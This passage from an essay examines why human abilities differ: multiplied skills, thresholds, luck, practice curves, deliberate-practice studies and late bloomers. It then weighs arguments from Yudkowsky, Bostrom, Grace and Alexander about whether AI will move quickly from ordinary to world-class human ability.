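The factor of 26 requires one person to be ahead at all eight steps, which would be rare if the abilities varied independently. Suppose the natural logarithm of each ability has an SD of 0.2, so that someone one SD above average is about 22% better than a typical colleague. If the abilities are independent, the logarithm of output has an SD of 0.2 × √8, or 0.57, and a researcher at the 99th percentile produces 3.7 times as much as the median. If the same people were ahead at everything, the SD would be 0.2 × 8, or 1.6, and the ratio would be 41. The ratio for physicists' papers was 3.8, close to the independent case, but this is weak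 evidence for independence because the 0.2 is only an illustration, and a smaller SD with correlated abilities would fit just as well.

Multiplying abilities together doesn't always produce a long tail. If output is the product of only two independent abilities, each with an SD of 15% of the mean, the top 1% of people produce less than 2% of the total.

Shockley's account fails where strength in one step can make up for weakness in another. Under his formula, a physicist who cannot write publishes nothing, but in practice a colleague can write the paper. In an exam, marks gained in algebra make up for marks lost in geometry, so the two scores add rather than multiply.

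*A Meta-Analysis of the Interactive, Additive, and Relative Effects of Cognitive Ability* (Van Iddekinge, Aguinis and colleagues, 2018) used data from at least 8,500 people and concluded that the effects of ability and motivation add together. Psychologists had long believed that they multiply, so that a talented person with no motivation achieves nothing. Jeffrey Vancouver and colleagues objected that the regression method behind the 2018 finding can detect multiplication but usually cannot show how much of the effect is additive. Van Iddekinge, Aguinis and colleagues replied in *Assessing and Interpreting Interaction Effects* that regression was only one of their methods. The dispute concerns two broad traits, so it doesn't refute Shockley's account of research, but it does make it risky to assume multiplication just because a job needs several abilities.

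### Thresholds

Some work yields nothing until a person is good enough. Suppose only people who score 100 or more on some scale of mathematical ability can prove a certain theorem. A mathematician at 101 proves it and one at 99 does not, though their abilities differ by only 2%. Jørgensen's programming task that 85 of 100 professionals failed to complete acceptably may have had such a threshold.

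A threshold need not be perfectly sharp to widen the gap between people. Suppose a proof has 20 steps and a single mistake ruins it. Someone who gets each step right 95% of the time completes the proof in 36% of attempts, while someone who gets each step right 80% of the time completes it in about 1%. The better mathematician, who is about 1.2 times as reliable at each step, is therefore about 31 times as likely to complete the proof.

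Over a whole career, the effects of thresholds partly average out, because mathematicians work on many problems of varying difficulty. A mathematician with a skill level of 101 will solve everything that one at 99 can solve plus a few more, so their total output may be almost the same. Partial credit has a similar effect. An examiner who gives marks for a good start will find a small gap between two people when a stricter examiner would give one full marks and the other none.

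Famous unsolved problems are also a misleading way to judge how much people differ. A problem becomes famous because almost everyone who tried it has failed. Even if people differed only slightly in ability, there would be some problems that only the best people could solve, and the median person would score zero on them.

### Luck and superstar rewards

Luck makes the results of a single contest more unequal, but it narrows the gap in how often the better player wins. Duersch and colleagues calculate that a player who is one standard deviation better than an opponent has an expected score of 73% in chess but 53% in two-player poker. With that advantage, a poker player needs about 105 matches to have a 75% chance of winning more than half of them, while a chess player needs three. They calculate that poker involves about as much skill as chess would if coin tosses decided three out of four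 games.

Studies disagree about how much poker and backgammon depend on skill. *Quantifying Skill and Chance* (2025) scores games from −1 for a coin toss to +1 for chess, and gives poker 0.33, on the side of skill, and backgammon zero. Duersch and colleagues find almost the same spread of player ratings in the two games and class both as mostly chance.

Professional poker players have only a slight advantage in each match, but some still make a living by playing a huge number of matches, often several at once, and looking for weak opponents. The average difference in rating between two opponents was 1.32 SDs in two-player poker, compared with 0.66 in chess. A professional can therefore earn many times as much as an amateur.

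Markets can widen the gaps in results further. The economist Sherwin Rosen explained in 1981 how slight differences in talent can lead to enormous differences in income. A publisher can print another copy of a textbook cheaply, and a student needs only one textbook on a subject. If every student picks the best one, an author whose book is 2% better than its nearest rival gets all the sales.

Cooks do not fit this pattern because each can make only so many meals. Even if everyone in a city agreed on who the best cook was, most of them would have to eat somewhere else. Mail carriers and surgeons can also serve only so many people. Books are easy to copy, so some of the contrast between the modest gaps in ordinary jobs and the huge ones in publishing would exist even if cooks and novelists varied equally in skill.

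### Old skills and new ones

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was easy to make computers match adults at draughts or intelligence tests, but hard to make them see and move as well as a one-year-old. He argued that our ancestors had been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so natural selection had made all of us superb at it. He called abstract thought "a new trick", perhaps less than 100,000 years old, that people had not yet mastered.

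Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, extends this idea to the differences between people. If a skill has mattered for survival over a very long time, selection should have left almost everyone with a good version of it, partly by weeding out harmful mutations. Erdil thinks genes could easily make one person ten times as productive as another at mathematical research, though nobody expects such a gap in metabolic efficiency. People then mistake skills that everyone has, such as walking, for simple ones, and think algebra is hard because some people are much better at it than others.

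Erdil acknowledges that a skill's age alone isn't enough to explain the gaps. Basic communication is very old, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. He suggests there was little selection pressure to communicate better, because being good at it is of little use when everyone else is bad at it. Reading poses the opposite problem for the theory. Writing is only a few thousand years old, yet most adults in countries with universal schooling can read a simple text.

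The example of reading also suggests a rival explanation, which is practice. Everyone spends thousands of hours looking at things and walking, while few people spend that long on algebra. Erdil therefore recommends comparing people with equal training, but most productivity studies do not control for training. Until researchers make that comparison across many skills, it will be hard to say how much of the pattern comes from evolution.

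*Fact checking Moravec's paradox* argues that nobody has tested the paradox on a fair sample of tasks. AI researchers tend to ignore tasks that are easy for both people and machines, such as judging how bright an image is, and tasks that are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. The remaining tasks are easy for one and hard for the other, so human and machine difficulty are bound to look like opposites. This is a serious objection to using the paradox to predict what AI will do next. It matters less for the observation that people differ little at seeing and a lot at algebra, because that observation doesn't depend on machines.

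### Who gets measured

A study of surgeons leaves out everyone who could not get into medical school, and most professions filter their members similarly. If a skill follows a normal curve and a profession admits only the top tenth of the population, the SD among its members is about 41% of the SD in the population. A researcher who measured only the members would badly underestimate how much people differ.

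Differences in who is included in the data can also distort comparisons between fields. Duersch and colleagues took their chess data from a large database of recorded games, their tennis data from men's professional tournaments, and their Go data from a website that anyone could join. Go's wider spread of ratings may therefore reflect a more mixed group of players as well as a deeper game.

Gaps can stay large even after filtering. The novelists in the bestseller data had passed a far harsher filter than most employers apply, and they still differed enormously. Leaving people out can even widen the measured spread. When Duersch and colleagues excluded players with only a few matches, the SD of the ratings rose in every game, probably because every player's rating started at zero and took many matches to move away from it.

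### Which of these would apply to a machine?

Machines face the same ceilings as people. A machine cannot beat a perfect player at noughts and crosses, and at any task it can outperform the best human only by as much as there is room to improve. A machine learning a game may have more trouble than people with strategies that beat each other in a cycle. Czarnecki and colleagues explain that training a program to beat a particular opponent may produce a trick that works on that opponent but fails against everyone else.

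Shockley's formula, which multiplies a worker's abilities at each step, also applies to AI, but the size of the human gaps does not carry over. Two physicists might differ by 50% at each step, whereas a machine might write a thousand times as fast as either but be unable to choose a good problem. Under the formula, that machine produces nothing on its own until its developers fix the missing step, and then its output could jump. In practice, a person can often do that step in the meantime.

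Machines face thresholds too, but they can get over some of them by trying repeatedly. If a program has a 1% chance of finding a proof on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, it has a 63% chance of finding one within 100 attempts. A person could do the same, but would need far more time. The method works only if someone or something can tell a correct proof from a wrong one.

Luck in the cards affects poker programs as much as it affects people, so even an excellent program will lose many individual matches. Superstar rewards, however, come from the market rather than the task.

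Human evolutionary history matters for machines only as a clue to which abilities human brains perform with highly refined methods that engineers may find hard to match. Erdil expects AI to automate a task sooner if the best people far outperform the median after equal training, but he treats this as one signal among many.

A study's choice of whom to measure doesn't change the task, but it can mislead a forecaster about how much a machine has to improve. If the best surgeon in a study is twice as good as the median surgeon, that ratio covers only the top part of the human range, and a machine starting from base skill also has to cover the rest.

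## What takes a person from novice to expert to world-class?

Every expert started with base skill, so part of the gap between an ordinary adult and an expert comes from training and would close if the ordinary adult did the same work. The rest would remain. Psychologists have argued for decades about how large each part is. Forecasters care about the answer because developers can give a machine large amounts of training.

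### The learning curve

People usually improve quickly at a new task and then more and more slowly. In the 1950s, the British researcher Edward Crossman studied ten women who operated cigar-making machines in the same factory. Rosenbaum and Janczyk (2019), in *Who is or was E. R. F. W. Crossman*, report that the more experienced women worked faster, and that times were still falling slightly after more than ten million cigars. Because this trend compares women with different amounts of experience, some of it may come from slow workers leaving the job.

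Crossman thought that workers stumble on small variations in method and keep the ones that save time. The better the current method, the longer it takes to find an improvement by chance.

Psychologists call the resulting curve the power law of practice. Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom argued in 1981 that it holds across the full range of human tasks. In the notation used here, their formula is:

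T = a·N^(−b)

T is the time a person takes on the Nth attempt, a is the time on the first attempt, and b sets how fast the person improves. Suppose the first attempt takes 100 seconds and b is one third. Each further saving of ten seconds then costs more practice than the last:

| Time per attempt falls from | Extra attempts needed |
|---|---|
| 60 to 50 seconds | 3 |
| 50 to 40 seconds | 8 |
| 40 to 30 seconds | 21 |
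| 30 to 20 seconds | 88 |
| 20 to 10 seconds | 875 |

On this curve, halving the time always takes eight times as much total practice. Someone who has practised for a year needs seven more years at the same rate to become twice as fast.

The pattern extends to some much larger tasks. The science fiction writer Isaac Asimov took nearly 20 years to write his first 100 books but a little under four to write his fourth 100, according to the Psychonomic Society's *Power Steps to Perfection*. Practice probably wasn't the only cause, because Asimov had given up full-time teaching by then and many of his later books were anthologies.

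The formula describes speed, which matters more in making cigars than in playing music. Rosenbaum and Janczyk point out that a violinist who practises a slow movement for years isn't trying to finish it sooner. Nobody can predict a chess player's future rating from the cigar makers' curve either. But the general shape carries over, because early gains are large and later ones take more practice.

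### Smooth averages and uneven learners

Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort (2000) argued that the power law comes from averaging many people together. When they looked at learners one at a time, an exponential curve usually fitted better:

T = a·e^(−bN) + c

Here c is the time that practice cannot remove, and a is the time that it can. Each attempt cuts the remaining removable time by the same proportion, whereas under the power law that proportion shrinks with practice.

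Averaging across learners can turn the second formula into something like the first, because the average's percentage rate of improvement slows even when each learner's stays constant. If one learner halves the removable time every 10 attempts and another every 100, their average removable time at first falls by nearly 4% per attempt. After 100 attempts the fast learner has almost no removable time left, so the average falls at the slow learner's rate of 0.7%.

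Later work mostly supports the exponential. In one experiment that Rosenbaum and Janczyk describe, 16 people traced shapes while looking in a mirror. The exponential fitted individuals' errors better, but the power law fitted the average better. *Refining the Law of Practice* (Evans, Brown and colleagues, 2018) favoured a delayed exponential, in which learners improve slowly at first, then speed up and finally level off. This curve did best in a clear majority of the kinds of experiment examined.

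If the exponential curve is right, people with years of practice are close to their own limits, and the differences that remain between them mostly reflect different limits. If a power law without a fixed floor is right, the slower of two experts could still improve by practising more. But a good fit reveals little about how people learn. When Rosenbaum and Janczyk simulated Crossman's random search for better methods, both curves accounted for more than 99% of the variation in how often improvements turned up.

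Both formulas also assume that a person improves steadily, and many people don't. In *Where Should Researchers Look for Strategy Discoveries*, Destefano and Gray (2016) had nine students each play Space Fortress for 31 hours. In this video game, the player flies a small ship, shoots at a fortress and deals with mines that chase the ship. The average score followed a textbook learning curve, but none of the nine individual curves did. They had flat stretches and sudden drops and jumps.

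One player's score dropped in the nineteenth hour and then jumped in the twentieth. Judging by the game logs, the player seems to have been learning a new way to fly when the score dropped. A mine appears five seconds after the player destroys the fortress or another mine. The player had earlier tried destroying the fortress so fast that no mine appeared, but this lost about 20% of the score because mines are worth points. The new method was to damage the fortress until a final double shot would finish it, wait for a mine, destroy the mine and then destroy the fortress within a second. After 25 hours, another player found a further refinement that the game's designers had not foreseen.

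Destefano and Gray inferred these changes of method from the logs, and they chose to study this drop because a leap followed it. Some drops just reflect a bad day. But in *Plateaus, Dips, and Leaps*, Gray and Lindstedt (2016) found similar patterns when they reanalysed two classic studies of individual learners. They consider new methods the key to surpassing one's teachers.

A flat stretch in performance therefore doesn't prove that someone has reached a limit. *Plateaus and Asymptotes* distinguishes a plateau, where progress has stopped but could resume, from an asymptote, a level the learner approaches but cannot pass. According to the article, researchers in the 1980s worried about experts who had settled at a stable level below what they could achieve. If many experts are in that position, part of the gap between them and world-class performers exists because they have not found or learned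 a better method.

### What changes inside the learner

William Chase and Herbert Simon (1973) looked for the source of chess skill in memory. They showed a master, a good club player and a beginner positions from real games for five seconds each, then had them rebuild each position on an empty board. On the first try, the master placed about 16 of roughly 25 pieces correctly, the club player 8 and the beginner 4. When Chase and Simon arranged the pieces at random, the master's advantage disappeared.

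The experiment had only three participants. Later experiments with more players found that masters keep a small advantage on random boards, perhaps because a few familiar patterns turn up by chance. The main result has held up well. Masters see groups of pieces where beginners see single ones, and their memory is not better in general. Psychologists call such a group a chunk, because memory handles it as one unit. For example, a master sees a king behind three pawns as one chunk, while a beginner sees four separate pieces.

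In *Learning by Chunking*, Rosenbloom and Newell (1982) used the same idea to explain the power law. They modelled a task in which a person sees ten lights, some of them on, and presses the matching buttons. There are 1,023 possible patterns. A beginner handles the lights one by one, but with practice learns pairs, then larger groups, and so needs fewer steps.

Larger chunks save more time when they appear, but they appear less often. A given setting of two lights comes up in about a quarter of trials, a given setting of five in about one in 32, and a given pattern of all ten in one in 1,023. Each new chunk is therefore useful less often than the earlier ones, so progress slows.

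Rosenbloom and Newell's simulation of 72,633 trials produced a power law, much like the human data, but only after they slowed the program's learning. The first version would have mastered every pattern after three or four passes through the full set, so they had the program learn a chunk at only 1% of its opportunities. The simulation shows that chunking can produce the human curve, but it doesn't rule out other mechanisms.

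Chunks also enabled one of the largest improvements psychologists have recorded. Chase and Anders Ericsson trained a student, known as S.F., to repeat strings of random digits. He began with an ordinary span of seven digits and reached 79 after about two years. S.F. was a keen runner and turned the digits into running times, so 3492 became 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, a very fast mile. He then learned to organise these times into larger groups.

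His span for letters didn't improve. He had learned a method for digits, but his underlying memory stayed the same. The researchers taught the method to another runner, who also improved greatly.

S.F.'s digit span grew to 11 times its starting length, a far bigger ratio than the usual two or three in Wechsler's comparisons of people's abilities. Someone who met him only after the training could easily have mistaken the difference for exceptional aptitude. But the task was unusually favourable because most of the gain came from one trick that somebody could explain, whereas no known trick would let an ordinary physicist do 11 times as much physics.

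### How much does practice explain?

Ericsson went on to argue that training explains most expert skill. His main evidence came from violinists at a music academy in West Berlin. *The Role of Deliberate Practice* (Ericsson, Krampe and Tesch-Römer, 1993) compared ten students whom the professors considered potential soloists, ten good students and ten training to be music teachers. Each student estimated how much they had practised alone in each year since taking up the violin.

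By age 18, the best group had averaged about 7,400 hours of practice, the good group 5,300 and the future teachers 3,400. Ericsson and his co-authors attributed such differences to deliberate practice, meaning effortful work on specific weaknesses, with feedback and usually with a teacher. Journalists later turned the finding into a rule, which the original paper did not propose, that anyone needs 10,000 hours to become an expert.

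The study had obvious weaknesses. The violinists had to remember how they spent their childhood, and the interviewers knew which group each belonged to. It was also unclear whether practice led to skill or the reverse, since a child who improves quickly gets more praise and better teachers and may practise more as a result.

Macnamara and Maitra repeated the study in *The role of deliberate practice in expert performance* (2019), with 13 violinists in each group and interviewers who didn't know which group each violinist was in. By age 20, the best and the good violinists had both practised for about 11,000 hours on average, and the least accomplished group for about 6,000. Practice accounted for 26% of the variation in skill, compared with 48% in the original study.

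Practice hours still separated the weakest group from the other two, but Macnamara and Maitra could not reproduce the difference in hours between the good and the best violinists. That fits the view that practice matters more for becoming an expert than for standing out among experts, although a study of 39 violinists at one level of training can't settle the question.

They also checked whether teacher-designed practice worked better than practice alone, as Ericsson's theory seemed to require. This practice explained no more of the variation, and the violinists rated it less relevant to their progress.

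Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald (2014) had already pooled 88 studies with about 11,000 participants. The last column below converts their percentages into correlations, which show how many SDs above average someone performs, on average, if their practice is one SD above average.

| Field | Share of variation that practice explains | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 26% | 0.51 SD |
| Music | 21% | 0.46 SD |
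| Sports | 18% | 0.42 SD |
| Education | 4% | 0.20 SD |
| Professions | Under 1% | Under 0.10 SD |

Macnamara says that practice is important but "less important than has been argued" (*Becoming an Expert Takes More Than Practice*, Association for Psychological Science). Kaufman (2016) stresses how much its effect differs between fields (*Practice Alone Does Not Make Perfect, Studies Find*).

Ericsson objected that the pooled studies counted many activities that did not meet his definition of deliberate practice, and that hours don't measure the quality of practice. Both points have some force, since playing favourite tunes for an hour is different from working on a weak left hand for an hour. His critics reply that his definition has changed over the years, which makes the theory hard to test.

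The table covers gaps among people who already do the activity, so it gives very little information about the gap between base skill and expert. Studies of professionals, for example, leave out everyone without the training. If every surgeon in a study had exactly ten years of training, practice would explain 0% of the variation in their skill, even though none of them could operate without that training. The last row therefore doesn't mean that training makes no difference to surgeons or pilots.

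For the same reason, we shouldn't attribute to aptitude everything that practice doesn't explain. The rest also reflects luck, teaching, starting age, health and errors in measuring skill, which are probably large in the professions.

Fernand Gobet and Guillermo Campitelli (2007) asked 104 chess players in Argentina, from weak club players to grandmasters, how much they had practiced. Those who became masters took about 11,000 hours of practice on average, but one needed only about 3,000 and another more than 23,000. Some players had put in over 25,000 hours without becoming masters.

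Practice alone does not easily explain why one player needed eight times as many hours as another to become a chess master. Faulty memory or better coaching may account for some of the difference, and players who started young had an advantage. Even so, the slowest master had spent 20,000 more hours on chess than the fastest, or about 14 years at four hours a day.

### Early stars and adult champions

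In *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance*, Güllich, Barth and colleagues (2025) reviewed data on 34,839 adult performers of international standing, including athletes, Nobel laureates, composers and chess players. They found that early stars and adult stars were nearly 90% different people, which suggests that aptitude either changes or is hard to see in childhood.

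That figure needs to be calculated carefully. In sport, 82% of athletes who compete internationally as juniors never do so as seniors, and 72% of senior internationals had not competed internationally as juniors. So out of 100 junior internationals, 18 also compete internationally as seniors. Those 18 make up 28% of the senior internationals, which means there are about 64 seniors. The two groups contain about 146 different people, and 18 of them, or 12%, belong to both.

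Early success can be a very good sign even when the overlap is only 12%. The odds of becoming a senior international are about 49 times as high for junior internationals as for other young athletes. But junior internationals make up under 1% of young athletes, so most senior internationals come from the rest.

The review also claims that people who reach the very top tend to perform worse early on than those who end up just below them. Chess players who ranked in the world's top three at some point between April 2015 and March 2024 were on average 48 Elo points stronger at their peak than those who only ranked fourth to tenth, but 62 points weaker at age 14. Nobel laureates' work also had less impact early on than that of nominees who never won. World-class athletes had practised their main sport less than national-class athletes and had spent more time on other sports, typically two over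 nine years.

Macnamara, a co-author of the review, told Scientific American (*Here’s how much practice you need to become the best*) that this pattern contradicts the idea that people reach the top by starting early and doing as much deliberate practice as possible. Güllich and colleagues suggest that people who try several fields are more likely to find one that suits them, learn how to learn, and avoid burnout and injury.

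They reject the idea that the pattern is a statistical artefact, arguing that the narrow range of skill among top performers might weaken a positive relationship but should not reverse it. But some kinds of selection can reverse it. If coaches keep former junior stars on national teams partly because of their old results, but pick late developers only if they are exceptionally good, the late developers on the team will be better on average, even if early success helps everyone. World chess rankings are less open to favouritism, but that comparison includes only 24 players.

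This doesn't suggest that champions can do without training. Güllich and colleagues say that many world-class adults practised a great deal and were better than most of their peers when young. National-class and world-class athletes are far more like each other than like the general public. Among people with that much training, a few thousand extra hours no longer predict who will be best.

### The range if everyone were fully trained

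The evidence suggests that most of the gap between base skill and expert skill comes from a lack of training, at least in skills that ordinary people can learn. A thousand years ago, the median adult could not write or do written arithmetic, and mass schooling changed that without any change in people's brains. Aptitude, method and luck count for more in the gap between expert and world-class. This division is rough, because aptitude also affects who becomes an expert, as the chess players who never became masters show.

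A forecaster could therefore ask how wide the human range would be if everyone had trained fully. Some people in online debates about AI takeoff have tried to answer this for Go. Go players measure differences in strength in handicap stones, the extra stones the weaker player puts on the board before the game. One amateur rank is worth about one stone, and 30 to 40 ranks separate a newcomer from the best professionals.

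The argument is that most newcomers to Go are weak only because they have never studied it. With serious practice, the median person might reach a few dan, the level of a strong amateur. On that guess, if both trained extensively, only about ten stones would separate an unusually untalented person from the best player alive. One rough estimate is that each doubling in the size of a Go program's neural network is worth about one stone, so ten stones would correspond to a network about 1,000 times as large.

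That would make the human range in Go look much narrower. The decades that programs spent below professional level would mostly reflect the gap in skill between people who had studied Go and people who hadn't, rather than differences in what human brains can learn.

This adjustment is probably in the right direction, but the number ten is poorly supported, because nobody has given a random sample of adults 10,000 hours of Go lessons. The people who practise that much are mostly those who were good at it early and enjoyed it, so their results make the median person's prospects look better than they are. Gobet and Campitelli's players had chosen to play chess, and some still failed to become masters after 25,000 hours.

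Training everyone would also raise the top level of play. Today's best player is the best of those who took up Go as children and had good teachers. If eight billion people had that chance, some would probably surpass the current champion, so the range of skill would shrink by less than the weakest players improved.

*New Developments in Understanding Skilled Performance* treats whether equal practice narrows the gaps between people as one of two enduring questions about skill. The answer depends partly on the task. Slower learners can catch up in a task with a limited amount to learn, such as typing, because everyone approaches the same ceiling. In a field such as medicine or physics, where there is always more to know, fast learners can keep pulling ahead.

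How we measure the gap between two people also affects whether practice seems to narrow or widen it. Suppose both take 100 seconds on their first attempt and their times follow power laws, one with b = 0.3 and the other with b = 0.4. After ten attempts they are 10 seconds apart, and the slower one takes 1.26 times as long. After 10,000 attempts they are only 4 seconds apart, but the slower one takes 2.5 times as long.

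The range among fully trained people helps show how much human brains differ in what they can learn. It is the wrong range for estimating how long AI will take to go from the level of an ordinary untrained adult to above the best human, because most of the people AI will be compared with in practice are untrained. A forecaster who narrows the range to ten stones has to start timing when AI reaches the level of the weakest fully trained person, which may be long after it first beats a beginner.

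### Where machine training differs from human practice

Hours of human practice don't convert into computation for machines, because a person who sits down to learn Go can already see the board, understand the rules and plan ahead. The 10,000 hours of practice build on those abilities. Such basic abilities may be harder for a machine than the ones people have to practise, as Moravec observed of sight and movement.

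Programs can also practice far more than people. A player who spends 10,000 hours on hour-long games plays at most 10,000 of them, which takes nearly seven years at four hours a day. A Go program can play millions of games against itself in days, though it also needs far more games than a person to reach the same level.

Once a machine has learned a skill, its developers can copy that skill to a million other machines. But each generation of people has to learn from scratch, so some of the gap between novices and experts always remains, however good the teaching is.

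Developers can also change the learner by building a larger network or a better learning method, whereas a chess player with an unsuitable memory has to work around it. The division between training and aptitude matters a great deal for people, but it is much less firm for machines because money and research can improve both.

Human champions emerge from an enormous search. Millions of children try football, and the few who suit it best become professionals. AI companies train only a few leading models, but they can first test many methods on smaller ones and keep those that work, without waiting twenty years to see which were promising.

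A general-purpose language model can learn from law and chemistry textbooks in the same training run, whereas a person who trains as a lawyer usually has no time to train as a chemist too. In subjects that people have written about extensively, a model may never spend long at base skill, because it has the training that separates experts from most adults. This is less likely in surgery, because much of what a surgeon learns is manual skill that few people have written down.

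## Does the similarity of human brains mean AI will cross the human range quickly?

Training explains much of the gap between novices and experts, but people with the same training still differ. According to one well-known argument, those remaining differences are tiny by the standards of machine design, because all human brains are built almost alike. If so, an AI system that reached the level of an ordinary person would soon pass the best people.

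Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, made this argument in his 2008 essay *My Childhood Role Model*. He thought people pictured intelligence as a line with the "village idiot" at one end and Einstein at the other. He drew a much longer line, with a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all near the left end. He wrote that the village idiot and Einstein both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and perhaps differ by a few minor genetic "engine tweaks".

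The philosopher Nick Bostrom took up the idea in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), writing that a dumb and a clever person have "nearly indistinguishable minds" if we set aside our human viewpoint (quoted by organism.earth). In a 2015 talk excerpted by the research centre CSER, he said AI might take many years to reach the level of a mouse, many more to reach a chimpanzee's and more again to reach the village idiot's, but would then be beyond the physicist Ed Witten "a few moments later".

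The argument has four steps:

1. One scale of intelligence can rank all minds, including those of animals and machines.
2. Human brains are nearly identical in design.
3. The distance from the village idiot to Einstein is therefore tiny compared with the distance from a mouse to the village idiot.
4. A machine that has covered the longer distance will therefore cover the shorter one quickly.

Even if the first three steps are right, "quickly" could still mean years. Suppose AI takes 40 years to get from mouse to village idiot, and the distance from village idiot to Einstein is a twentieth as long. At a steady pace, AI would cover that distance in two years. It would take Bostrom's "few moments" only if the distance were far shorter or progress sped up enormously.

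### The room above Einstein

Yudkowsky also argues in his essay that minds far better than Einstein's are possible. Evolution shaped human brains for hunting and for arguing over who gets the meat, so he found it remarkable that anyone could use one for physics. People have trillions of synapses and still struggle to multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads. If an important insight takes five minutes, someone who had them continuously for 16 hours a day would have 5,760 in a month, far more than anyone actually has.

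These examples suggest there is a lot of room above human ability, but they don't show how long AI will take to get from an ordinary person's level to Einstein's. AI could have vast room to improve beyond Einstein and still take a long time to reach his level. In noughts and crosses, by contrast, there is no room above the best human play, yet a programmer needs only an afternoon to write a program that plays perfectly.

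### Can one scale rank all minds?

Yudkowsky recalls showing his diagram to the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter in 2006. Hofstadter replied that Einstein should be "way off on the right".

Anna Salamon suggested in the comments on Overcoming Bias, the blog where the essay first appeared, that one of them may have had design effort in mind and the other performance. AI Impacts also draws this distinction. Salamon thought the gap in design effort between chimpanzees and humans was obviously far larger than the gaps between humans, because the genetic differences took so much longer to evolve. She thought this was less clear for performance, since neither a chimpanzee nor the village idiot has contributed much to physics.

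Yudkowsky agreed that it was less clear, but doubted that the two scales would differ as much as his readers thought. He pointed out that anyone can produce an enormous gap by choosing a biased scale, such as the number of times a mind has invented general relativity. He wanted to measure whatever in a mind produces accomplishments. If one of two identical Einsteins spent his adult life locked in an asylum, he would accomplish far less than the other but be just as intelligent.

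Design effort is a more useful measure for forecasting AI, but the forecast depends on how much effort engineers need. Evolution's effort may be a poor guide to that, as Moravec's contrast between sight and abstract thought suggests.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, reject the idea of a single scale of intelligence. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals, across many kinds of goals and environments. Turning that into one number requires listing the kinds of tasks and deciding how much each counts. Equally reasonable weights might give the same system very different scores, and there is no correct set of weights.

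They expect AI to be a "strange intelligence", superhuman at some tasks and worse than ordinary people at others, sometimes within the same field. An image classifier that correctly identifies thousands of objects may confuse a strawberry with a toy poodle. People have odd weaknesses too, such as being fooled by optical illusions, but we are used to those.

One reply is that we don't need a scale for all possible minds. An employer who wants to know whether a machine can replace an accountant can weigh tasks by how much they matter in accounting. We can also avoid a general scale by applying the argument about brains to one task at a time. The argument then implies that AI will go from ordinary to world-class quickly at each task, though perhaps in different years for different tasks.

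But this weaker version no longer supports Bostrom's picture of AI suddenly overtaking humans. Suppose a job needs ten abilities, and AI takes one year to cross the human range in each but starts on a new one only every two years. It would then take 19 years to surpass people at all ten. For most of that time, it would be far better than any human at some parts of the job and useless at others.

### Broken rocket cars

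The second step, that human brains are nearly alike, is hard to dispute. But it is much less clear that this similarity makes the differences between them small in engineering terms.

Yudkowsky's list of brain parts that all humans share is not enough to show that human minds are close in intelligence. A reader of Overcoming Bias noted, in support of Yudkowsky, that a mouse also has a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum. But if sharing these parts were enough to make two minds close in intelligence, a mouse would be close to Einstein too.

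Katja Grace, who founded AI Impacts, made a more basic objection in *Making or breaking a thinking machine* (2015). She asks us to imagine a yard full of rocket cars that look almost the same. Some can drive at hundreds of miles per hour, while others barely move. Someone building a car from scratch might conclude that once it can keep up with the slowest car in the yard, it will soon match the fastest.

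The similarity of human brains does not imply that AI will cross the human range quickly, because two systems that perform equally badly can need very different amounts of work to improve. If a rocket car is slow because its fuel tank is broken, a mechanic could fix it in an afternoon, since nearly all the design work for a fast car is already done. The builder of an equally slow home-made car has done none of that work and might need two centuries to catch up. Similarly, a person with a severe cognitive impairment may have a nearly complete design for a brilliant mind with something broken in it, while a machine that performs equally badly may have no such design.

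Grace also applies the argument to an extreme case. A dead person's brain can closely resemble a living person's, but when AI passed the level of a dead human long ago, nobody took that as a sign that it was about to pass living humans.

Genetics gives a reason to expect such breakage. Every generation brings new harmful mutations, and natural selection removes old ones because their carriers have slightly fewer surviving children. The number of harmful mutations per person therefore settles where gains and losses balance:

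average number per person = new mutations per person per generation / share removed per generation

Suppose each person has one new mutation that slightly harms the brain, and selection removes 1% of the existing ones in each generation. The average person then carries 100. In the simplest model, the number has a standard deviation of √100, or 10, across people, so about one person in 40 carries fewer than 80 and a similar share carries more than 120. If each mutation lowers a test score by one point, the first group will outscore the second by more than 40 points on average.

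The numbers are invented, but they show why Grace thinks we can learn so little from the spread of human intelligence. The calculation doesn't depend on how hard it would be to design a better brain, so we would see the same spread whether the next improvement were easy to find or almost impossible. Grace allows that the spread would be informative if the damage done by a typical mutation were closely related to the difficulty of designing a slightly smarter human.

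Her argument removes a reason to expect AI to cross the human range quickly, but it doesn't show that the crossing will be slow. It also works best for people with severe impairments. An average physicist and Einstein both had brains that worked well, and we don't know whether Einstein's had fewer broken parts or better ones. An AI system could also have a single fault that holds it back, and fixing that fault would make its ability jump suddenly.

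AI Impacts suggests two kinds of evidence about human brains that could tell us more. If human intelligence had been rising quickly because of new features in the brain's structure, good new designs would seem easy to find. If people became much smarter when their brains spent more energy on thinking, we might expect large gains from giving machines more computation.

### Why might the human range be so wide?

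The blogger Scott Alexander at first found Yudkowsky's argument convincing. He then read Grace's evidence that programs had taken decades to cross the human range in chess and other games. In *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (Slate Star Codex, 2017), he looked for an explanation that would fit both the argument and the evidence, but had doubts about every one he found.

He first considered harmful mutations. He thought they could explain why people differ, but not why those differences should look large compared with the gap between a mouse and an average person, since harmful mutations are not what separates mice from humans.

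He then considered whether most people can use only a little of their brain's power for a task like chess. He imagined a girl whose parents have locked her $5,000 gaming computer so that it runs only the building game *Minecraft*. She needs a calculator, so she builds one out of blocks in the game. It manages a couple of operations per second, although the computer itself is extremely fast. Human brains may be similar. They do very complicated calculations to catch a ball, yet most people can't multiply two two-digit numbers in their heads. On this view, a weak chess player plays with something like the *Minecraft* calculator, while a master has found a way to use the visual system, which would fit masters' reports that they simply see patterns on the board.

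If that is right, the range should be wide in chess and narrow in tasks that brains evolved to do. Alexander thought driving was such a task, because it mostly involves recognising objects and moving around them. But in 2017 it seemed to him that self-driving cars had been stuck for some time between the worst and the best human drivers. This is only one example, and it is weak evidence because a car that can see well may still lack the judgement to handle an icy road.

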